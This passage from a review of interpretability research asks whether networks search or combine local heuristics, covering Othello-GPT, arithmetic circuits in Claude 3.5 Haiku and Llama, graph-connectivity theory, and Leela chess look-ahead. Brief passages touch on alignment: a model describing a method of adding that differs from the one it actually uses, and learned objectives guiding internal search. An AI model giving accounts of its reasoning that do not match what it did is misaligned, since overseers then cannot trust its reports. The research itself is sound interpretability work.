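Heuristic search algorithms such as A* use an estimate to decide where to look next. Path merging uses no such estimate. Every node's set grows in every layer, wherever the goal is. The model uses the goal only after the sets are finished, when it checks only whether each branch leads there.

This is feasible because the graphs are small and the prompt lists them in full. For 41 nodes, the reachable sets contain at most 41 × 41 = 1,681 yes-or-no entries, spread over existing token positions. A game or a proof has far too many options to expand in full, and the prompt does not list them. A network would need to learn to judge which options are worth exploring, and the experiments on path merging provide no evidence that transformers learn to do this.

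Saparov and colleagues use "heuristic" for a shortcut that lets a model avoid searching, and they designed the balanced graphs to make such shortcuts useless. But a cue that could replace a search could usually also guide one, so removing such cues probably left the model with nothing to guide a search. It would then have to search exhaustively, if it searched at all.

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer decoders to write shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes. The models reached 99.42% accuracy. The first layer gives every edge a vector, and edges that are close together in the graph get similar vectors. In the second layer, some heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target. The model then appears to take the edge whose vector is closest to the vectors of the target's edges. Cohen and colleagues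 found no sign of a search that expands layer by layer.

Cohen and colleagues wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, with vectors calculated directly from the graph's structure, and it scored 99.32%. The learned vectors also correlate strongly with the calculated ones. This is useful further evidence because two different methods can agree this often, especially on such small graphs. If this account is right, the model doesn't search but uses a good heuristic, always moving to the neighboring node with the shortest estimated distance to the goal. Its mistakes are consistent with this, since they tend to occur where several paths are almost as short as the best one and an approximate distance is least reliable.

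The distinction also matters for Hubinger and colleagues' concern about learned objectives. In path merging, the prompt supplies the goal and the model tests whether a node belongs to a set, which leaves little room for a learned score. A guided search would use such a score. To find one, researchers would have to show that a network follows some branches further than others because it rates them more highly, and that changing the ratings changes which branches it follows.

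## When networks learn local rules instead of an algorithm

A small path-finder that always steps to the neighbour with the shortest estimated distance to the goal uses one good rule instead of search. According to the main alternative to the search account, trained networks mostly work this way, but with hundreds or thousands of rules. Each rule covers a small part of the task and raises or lowers the scores of some answers, and the total scores determine the output. No single rule has to be right every time. The best evidence for such collections of rules comes from a board game and from arithmetic.

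### Rules for small parts of an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces, and the trapped pieces change sides. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that learned from lists of random legal moves, without seeing a board or the rules. It predicts legal next moves with over 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier studies, which found that the network first works out the board state and then uses it to predict legal moves. Linear probes can read from the middle layers whether a square is empty, "mine" (owned by the player to move) or "yours", and editing the activations along the probes' directions changes the predicted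 moves.

In 2024, researchers found many separate rules inside Othello-GPT, rather than a short procedure like the one a programmer would write, which updates a stored board after every move. For example, when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, because a piece at A4 can capture along that row, but the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 still belongs to the player to move. The network then needs more layers to settle these squares, though it eventually gets them right. Across many games, the probes' readings for a square rose and fell from layer to layer, as expected if the network were adding up fallible rules.

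The researchers found similar rules for legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of pieces along a line that make some move legal, and 610 neurons each detected a group of these arrangements almost perfectly (an F1 score above 0.99). Removing such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 (counting from 0) lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other squares. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers' best guess was that the network is a collection of independent rules, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

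To test how well such rules describe the network, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, predicting its activity from at most four successive questions about the board. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then removed the neurons that detect one particular line of pieces. In positions where only that line made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different line made the same move legal. These figures exclude squares near the centre, where the effect was less specific. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. However, the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways to detect that it is legal. More than half of the layer's neurons also did not fit a short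 rule.

The limit on serial steps helps explain why the network doesn't update a board move by move. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers. The board after move 20 is complete only in a high layer, and the network can't pass it down to the lower layers that process move 21. Making quick guesses in early layers and correcting them in later ones may be close to the best solution such a network can learn.

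### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Othello-GPT is a small network with one task. In 2025, researchers used feature circuits to trace how a general language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes "36+59=". They found two sets of features working in parallel.

| Pathway | Read from the two numbers | Combined | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One is near 36, the other near 60 | "near 36 plus near 60" | The sum is near 92 |
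| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither pathway determines the answer alone. The rough-size pathway supports a range of numbers around 92, and the last-digit pathway supports every number that ends in 5. Together they favour 95, the only number both support strongly. The last-digit pathway works like a memorised addition table for single digits, which people use too. But people carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column, whereas this model gets the tens digit from the rough estimate.

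When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The circuit for that longer prompt contained the same two pathways and no carrying. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match its computation. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it searches.

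The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside explicit sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fires where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The rule is therefore local in the sense that it covers only certain numbers, but the model uses it in many tasks.

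### Many heuristics, or one method in many pieces

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues most directly that language models do arithmetic with collections of rules. The researchers studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads in Llama3-8B carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce it.

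Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raised the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raised the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Three numbers in the range end in 8 (158, 168 and 178), and only 158 leaves that remainder. Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one such type of heuristic.

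They then switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched the heuristic, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that matched a particular problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of unrelated ones. Problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics already accounted for most of the arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint with good performance, 23,000 steps into a training run of 143,000, so they did not replace an earlier algorithm.

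Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from two of the same models and a close relative of a third, Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number a by its size and by its position on several dials, given by

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To add two numbers, a model starts each dial at the position of one number and turns it by the amount of the other. For 36 + 59, the dial with ten positions starts at 6 and turns by 9 to reach 5, while the dial with 100 positions reaches 95. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the large dial but 36 degrees apart on the dial with ten, so the small dials help distinguish the answer from nearby numbers. In GPT-J, patching in activations computed from this formula worked nearly as well as patching in the real ones. However, Kantamneni and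 Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two positions. Their formula also did worse than a generic summary of the activations on division and on multiplication by 1.5, so heuristics may still explain those operations better.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the dials to individual neurons. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the intermediate result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the intermediate result from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18, which the model also uses for weekdays and hours. Removing them cut accuracy on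 ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%.

Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. One fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another when two even numbers make an even one. Removing both shifts some probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Nikankin and colleagues would classify these neurons as two rules about odd and even numbers. Feucht and colleagues treat them as the dial with two positions, one part of a method for adding any two numbers in a certain range. The knockout experiments cannot distinguish these descriptions, because damaging one part of a dial, like removing a rule, would hurt the matching problems most.

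*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls the shared circuit "a truly general and reliable algorithm", but also describes it as several interacting mechanisms. The addition step is more reliable than the model's answers. The model correctly answered only 82% of month questions involving shifts of up to a year. But on questions it answered wrongly, copying the intermediate result into an ordinary sum still revealed the correct total in 63% of trials, so many errors arose later, when the model converted the total into a month. A model may also use both an algorithm and local rules for the same task. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that heuristics describe how models compare quantities, but adds that exact computation may exist alongside them.

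### When training favours the rule of thumb

None of these studies controlled the training data, so they can't show why training produced rules. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* does control it, for the task of deciding which nodes in a graph are connected by a path. The paper studies a simplified transformer that can learn either an algorithm or a rule of thumb, and distinguishes the two mathematically.

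The input is a table A with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and wherever a node meets itself. Leaving out a scaling factor, each layer computes

ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

where h holds what the network has worked out so far, W is the layer's learned matrix, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If W is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this multiplies three copies of A. An entry of A³ is positive exactly when a path of at most three edges joins the two nodes, which is why the range triples with every layer, to 3ᴸ edges after L layers. The paper proves that this limit is exact for networks without negative weights: an L-layer network can handle every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ, but not every graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. (The diameter is the largest distance between any two connected nodes.) In experiments, two-layer networks were reliable up to distance 9 and three-layer networks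 up to 27, and both failed beyond that.

If W consists entirely of ones, the same formula multiplies the number of edges at one node by the number at the other, counting each node's link to itself. This gives the rule of thumb that a path probably connects two nodes if both have many edges. The rule works on typical random graphs, where most such nodes are in one large cluster. It fails on a graph made of two separate groups of ten nodes, with every node joined to all the others in its group, because two nodes from different groups score 10 × 10 = 100 even though no path connects them. It also fails on a ten-node chain, whose two ends are connected but score only 2 × 2 = 4.

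Under the paper's assumptions, the learned matrix is always a mixture of these two parts, and the pairs of nodes in the training data determine which one grows.

| Pair of nodes | Score from the algorithm | Effect on the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, within 3ᴸ edges | Positive | Strengthens it early on, then little, since the algorithm suffices |
| Connected, but further apart | Zero | Strengthens it, since nothing else can raise the score |
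| Not connected | Zero | Weakens it, since it produces false alarms |

In a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs, both the algorithm and the rule of thumb grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps. The rule of thumb then shrank but did not disappear. When the training graphs stayed within the network's range, the algorithm made up nearly 100% of the learned matrix. Including a few training graphs beyond that range did no harm, and the network still solved unfamiliar chains perfectly as long as the algorithm's share stayed above about 90%.

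Ordinary transformers with more layers also failed on unfamiliar graphs when trained on unrestricted random ones, even though three layers are enough to cover any distance in a 20-node graph. They probably failed because too few training graphs had distances near the longest the deeper networks could handle, which made the data too easy for them.

If the same holds for language models, their training text should favour rules of thumb wherever the next token depends on a computation too long for one pass, such as when the text gives the result of a long calculation without the steps. In those cases a rough guess improves the prediction and the algorithm doesn't. This extrapolates from a simplified network and one task, but it gives a reason to expect heuristics even where an exact method exists.

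### The heuristics hypothesis and its critics

The "heuristics hypothesis" extends these findings to neural networks in general. A heuristic here is a simple, local function that a person can understand, such as a logical test, a bit of arithmetic or a lookup. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Under this hypothesis, networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training, and larger networks are more capable mainly because they have more heuristics and combine them better.

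A proponent of the view that networks learn local rules instead of an algorithm conceded that some versions of it are unfalsifiable, because a large enough collection of simple functions can reproduce any computation. Its falsifiable prediction is that people will understand the individual functions. The evidence is also probably biased toward simple rules, because interpretability tools detect them more easily than complicated structures.

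Critics pointed to experiments with shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Language models that write out their reasoning are unusually good at shifts of 13, which are common online. They also do better on small shifts than on large ones. Critics took this better performance on small shifts as a sign of a general, if error-prone, procedure, because a shift of one is rare in text but takes only one step. The proponent replied that a network could produce the same pattern if it had a rule for moving a letter forward one place and a limited ability to repeat it. But repeating a rule in this way is hard to distinguish from following a procedure, and the two sides largely agreed on what the network might be doing.

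A more basic objection, from circuit theory, is that an algorithm can look like a mass of unrelated rules when it runs on parallel hardware. A program that checks Othello moves may consist of a few nested loops, which an ordinary processor runs as a long series of local checks. Parallel hardware performs all the checks at once, so no loop is visible. Complexity theorists deal with this by asking whether one short program could generate the circuit for every input size. By that standard, the Othello rules would amount to an algorithm if they were all copies of one capture rule, shifted and rotated across the board. Rules learned separately should vary in quality and have gaps where training examples were rare.

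Search can be built from rules in the same way. Path merging explores a graph by repeating one local rule over several layers, and the depth-first search that Ma and Sojoudi analyse needs little more than two rules, one for moving forward and one for backtracking. The same network can therefore be described correctly as following rules at one level and as searching at another. The two descriptions conflict only if we add that the rules just recognise familiar patterns, without exploring or comparing options.

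### Observations that could separate the accounts

Testing a network on unfamiliar cases can help distinguish search from local rules, if researchers choose the cases well. A network may fail on very distant goals because its search runs out of layers, or succeed on new graphs because a local rule happens to work there too. The useful cases are those that the network has enough layers to solve by search, but where the likely local rules give wrong answers. The separate ten-node chains were a test of this kind, and they revealed flaws in a network that had been almost perfect on random graphs.

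Looking for a reusable evaluation step would be more direct. A network that compares options needs some way to score them, and learning a separate one for each option would be wasteful. If a component does this scoring for many options, removing it should disrupt choices of every kind, whereas removing an Othello neuron mainly affects one move. Feucht and colleagues copied an intermediate sum from one question to another, and the model used it. Researchers could similarly transplant the score of one route onto another and see whether the network chooses a different route.

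Othello-GPT and the arithmetic studies could not provide this evidence because their tasks don't require preferring one option over another. A sum has one answer, and Othello-GPT learned to give every legal move the same probability, good or bad. These studies show that networks often learn many narrow rules where a programmer would write a short algorithm, which makes rule collections a plausible default explanation. They don't show what happens when a network has to choose between options, such as when it picks a chess move without an external search program or chooses a rhyme before writing the line.

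## Whether game-playing networks look ahead

A chess network must prefer some legal moves to others, which neither addition nor Othello-GPT's task requires. The space is also explicit, because the rules determine which moves are legal in each position and what position each move produces. For decades, programmers have written chess engines that search this space, so researchers know what look-ahead would involve. Developers built the strongest chess networks to win games, so they had no reason to simplify the task or adjust the data to make search easier to find.

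Experiments on these networks have to separate look-ahead, which may follow only one line of play, from search, which compares several.

### Leela's network and the search around it

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a handwritten program for Monte Carlo tree search. The network has two outputs. Its policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The program uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to judge the positions it reaches. Moves with a higher probability or better results get more visits, and the engine plays the most visited move. The complete engine therefore searches by design, whether or not the network itself looks ahead. To study the network alone, researchers switch off the search program and run one forward pass per position.

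In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined T82, a chess-playing transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. T82 is not a language model. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and it outputs a move instead of a next token. It has no causal mask, so every square can attend to every other. A move's score depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square.

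*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that, for each position in Leela's games against itself, training pushes the policy towards the share of visits that the tree search gave each move. If 300 of 400 visits went through one move, the target for that move is 75%. The network thus learns to predict the outcome of a search in a single pass. It could do so by running a small search of its own, or by learning which features of a position usually go with the moves that searches favour.

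In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how the engine Stockfish would score chess moves. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion scores for training. On the website Lichess, the model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. (In these Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.) Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions in the tests also appeared in the training data, so the model could not have memorised most of the answers.

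The original title of Ruoss and colleagues' paper described their model as playing chess "without search", but that applies only to explicit search, since nobody had looked at what happens inside the network. The program around the network also compares moves, by running the network once for every legal move and playing the one with the highest predicted score. Ruoss and colleagues compared their model with other engines, including Leela's network with and without tree search.

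| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy head only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 steps of tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

To play with the value head alone, a program tries each legal move and evaluates the position it leads to. This single step of handwritten look-ahead is worth 126 points over the policy, and 400 steps of tree search are worth 566. Whatever the network does in one pass, it is a poor substitute for the search it learned from. (Ruoss and colleagues list T82 as a convolutional network, whereas Jenner and colleagues, who worked with its activations, describe a transformer.)

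### A knight sacrifice

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate on the third move, counting each player's moves separately. A rule based only on the current board would probably give a low score to moving a knight where a pawn can take it, so a network that finds this move may have taken the rook's move into account.

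Jenner and colleagues wanted many puzzles like this one. They started with 900,000 from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation of at least three moves. They then applied three filters:

- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation was predictable.

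About 22,500 puzzles remained after filtering. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The results therefore cover difficult tactical positions, many of them with sacrifices, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

Activation patching needs a second input for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept boards on which Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the weak network's estimate hardly fell. From these, they used the board that changed the weak network's output least. An alteration that changes Leela's output but not the weak network's is more likely to affect a later move than something obvious on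 the board.

They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the winning move's log odds fell:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the move's probability. In the knight puzzle, the alteration was on h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, when little information about the change had reached other squares. In the middle layers the most important square was h4, where the rook lands on the third move. In the late layers it was g6, whose final vector helps to determine the score of the knight's move.

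The same sequence appeared across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The comparison figure was 0.55, enough to reduce it from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of 61 other squares had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding only the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves.

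### How the later move reaches the first

If a rook's arrival on h4 is a reason to move the knight to g6, the network has to pass information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and patching L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight connected the first move's target square to the third move's. Setting the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would take a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

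The network also has to compute what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. These heads probably have simpler uses as well, such as registering which squares a piece attacks now.

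Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. Given the first move's target square t₁, the probe scores every square y with a formula that resembles an attention score:

P(t₃ = y) = softmax over y of ( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

Here h_y is the residual stream at square y, and U, V and c are learned. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. This accuracy is possible only because the filters kept puzzles that Leela can solve and that have one predictable continuation, so it does not measure how often the network represents later moves in ordinary games. In the published version, Jenner and colleagues add that their results also hold for the value head, which uses the same 15 layers.

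The probe, the patching and the attention heads are good evidence that Leela uses later moves in these puzzles. Some results fit a textbook search less well. Any full calculation must consider the opponent's reply, yet patching the reply's target square had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that hiding the best reply does not make the first move look worse. When the first two target squares differ, most of the effects are also weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 matters less than the rest of the head. The network may have mechanisms specifically for sacrifices.

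Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle, which they list as a main limitation. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, a process they say one might call search.

### Calculation or longer patterns

The blogger p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, rejected the conclusion that Leela runs a look-ahead algorithm. p.b. argued that the network has learned patterns that span several moves. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would include the condition that a rook can reach h4, so h4 would causally affect the network's output and a probe could detect it, even though the network never works through the moves. A look-ahead algorithm should generalize to unusual positions, whereas a pattern needs many training examples before all its conditions are right.

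The proposed test compared Leela's choice of move with its value head's estimate of the winning chances. If the network chooses the first move of a forced checkmate because it has found the checkmate, that estimate should be close to a certain win. The test used composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games, and selected 1,895 from a set of 193,704, each with a single winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. But in the checkmate problems it solved, its average estimate of White's winning chances was only about 40%, however long the checkmate took, compared with about 30% in those it failed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero even though Leela had picked the winning move.

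The network also solved longer checkmates more often than short ones, although longer checkmates are usually harder for people and search programs. This part of the test is less convincing, because composers tend to give short problems especially surprising first moves.

The look-ahead side replied that these problems may be too hard for Leela, in which case it would get many first moves right because they look natural, without computing the continuations that make them win. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by dropping puzzles that the weak network could solve. The look-ahead side also conceded that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of the network's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. The critic accepted that the results were compatible with a mixture, in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally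 helps.

By the end, the two sides had trouble finding an experiment whose result they would predict differently. One idea was to retrain Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to checkmate one of them. A general look-ahead routine should transfer to this task better than patterns about winning, but both sides expected the result to be hard to interpret. The value estimates are good evidence that Leela does not reliably calculate forced wins in unfamiliar positions, but much weaker evidence about the puzzles in the original study, which came from real games and which Leela solved with confidence.

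### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. In Cruz's notation, 112 means that the first two moves end on the same square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice, while 123 means that all three end on different squares.

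The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Head L12H12 mattered most for type 112, and no single head mattered much for type 123. L12H12 was also more important when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, seemed more important when it did not. A general look-ahead routine would not obviously require such specialization. But L12H12 appeared to treat the same arrangement of squares alike whether it occurred in moves 1 to 3 or 3 to 5, so the learned behavior is not tied to one distance into the future. Probes identified the seventh move's target square more accurately than they did in a random network, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz suggests that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

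Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good continuations, A and B, where Leela gave each a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of B's first move made A more likely, as expected, because the probabilities add up to 1 and anything that damages B helps A. But patching the target square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely too, so B's score must have depended on what happens two moves later. The same was true with A and B exchanged. L12H12 carried information back separately within each line.

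This is the best evidence that Leela follows more than one line. It also suggests a simple form of comparison, where each move's score reflects its own continuation and the softmax at the output gives the higher-scoring move more probability. But two learned patterns, each three moves long, could produce the same result, and Cruz acknowledges not being able to tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

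Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced rival moves through BT4, a newer Leela network. They replaced the feed-forward layers with transcoders and, similarly, each layer's attention with many small units that each pass a single number between squares. This partly fills a gap in ordinary feature circuits, which take the attention weights as given. They then switched off one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the probability of a particular move.

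For each position, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The average overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set, was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. It fell to 1.63% when the network rated one move clearly higher and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. In the positions with one clearly higher-rated move, features also affected others in their own set far more than features in the other set. The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

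Separate pathways are consistent with a parallel search, but also with a collection of separate rules for each move. A search should reuse one evaluation routine for many moves. Such reuse is hard to detect from the overlap figures because the analysis tracks features square by square, so one routine running on two squares could look like two unrelated pathways.

In one position, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, protected by a bishop on d3. BT4 assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than it assigns a pawn capture on g7. Some of BT4's features represent the squares that the opponent's rook defends. When Lin and colleagues edited one of these features so that the rook seemed to defend h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network takes the defence into account. But White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part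 in the checkmate, had an even larger effect.

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | With the feature for the g2 pawn switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave defensive considerations too much weight. A program that tried each legal move and tested for checkmate could not make this mistake. At least in this position, BT4 seems to add up many tactical cues, most of them sensible, without testing whether a move gives checkmate.

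### Correct moves that later layers override

A network can also find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues found this by adapting the logit lens to T82. They switched off the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer after a chosen one, kept the rescaling steps, and read a move from the policy head. When these shortened networks played as separate opponents, their ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 993 after layer 5 (counting from 0), 1082 after layer 10 and 2268 for the full network. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move changed from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

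Across positions, the spread of the probabilities stayed about the same from layer to layer, but the ranking of the moves changed, most of all in the last layers. If the lens is accurate, the network does not gradually narrow down a list of candidate moves, as some search programs do.

In many puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at a middle layer but later ranked another move above it. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line included a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ended in checkmate in 45.6%. The network played a quiet move instead of the winning move in 68.3%.

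With fifteen layers, one of the middle ones could favour the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the one special weight in L12H12 removed that move from first place 29.9% of the time. Look-ahead therefore contributed to the answer that the network later discarded. In 63.4% of all forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention part, so the final feed-forward part alone overturned it.

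Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for cautious moves, which they call a safety prior. They used Stockfish's older handwritten measures of features such as king safety and threats to compare the effects of the moves each layer ranked highest. In early and middle layers these moves tended to attack, while in late layers they did more to protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. For each measure, the researchers used ordinary positions to calculate the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for it, then pushed the activations along or against this direction.

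The best setting, which reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13, recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. In that set, the network now solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Some of the benefit must therefore come from generally bolder play, which puzzles tend to reward, rather than from recovering an answer the network had already found. The much higher rate for forgotten puzzles still supports the idea that caution was suppressing a computed solution.

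The training objective does not explain the errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of visits on average, so the network would have learned to play it if these positions had appeared in training. More likely, cautious moves work well in the positions that do appear, and the network also plays them in rare positions where they are wrong. The complete engine can recover because enough tree search overrides the network's initial mistake, but the network has no such correction when it plays without search.

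These results weaken two common inferences. Researchers who find a look-ahead mechanism cannot conclude that it determines the output, because a competing heuristic in a later layer may override it. They also cannot infer from a wrong move that the network failed to look ahead. The first problem also affects Wentworth's proposal to make a model safer by redirecting its internal search, because a new target would have little effect wherever other parts of the network determined the output.

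### Planning in recurrent Sokoban networks

The clearest case of search in a game-playing network comes from DRC, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Researchers introduced it in 2019 for tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC learned from rewards alone, with no planning program and no model of the game's rules. Giving it the first image of a level ten times before it had to move raised its success rate by 4.7%, which suggested that it could use extra time to plan.

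*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that probes can read plans from the network's activations and that changing these plans changes its behaviour. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra time, and they formed in a way that resembled a search from both ends at once. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. It also reports that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box.

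Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, that match the layout of the level. In 59 of these, which the paper calls path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

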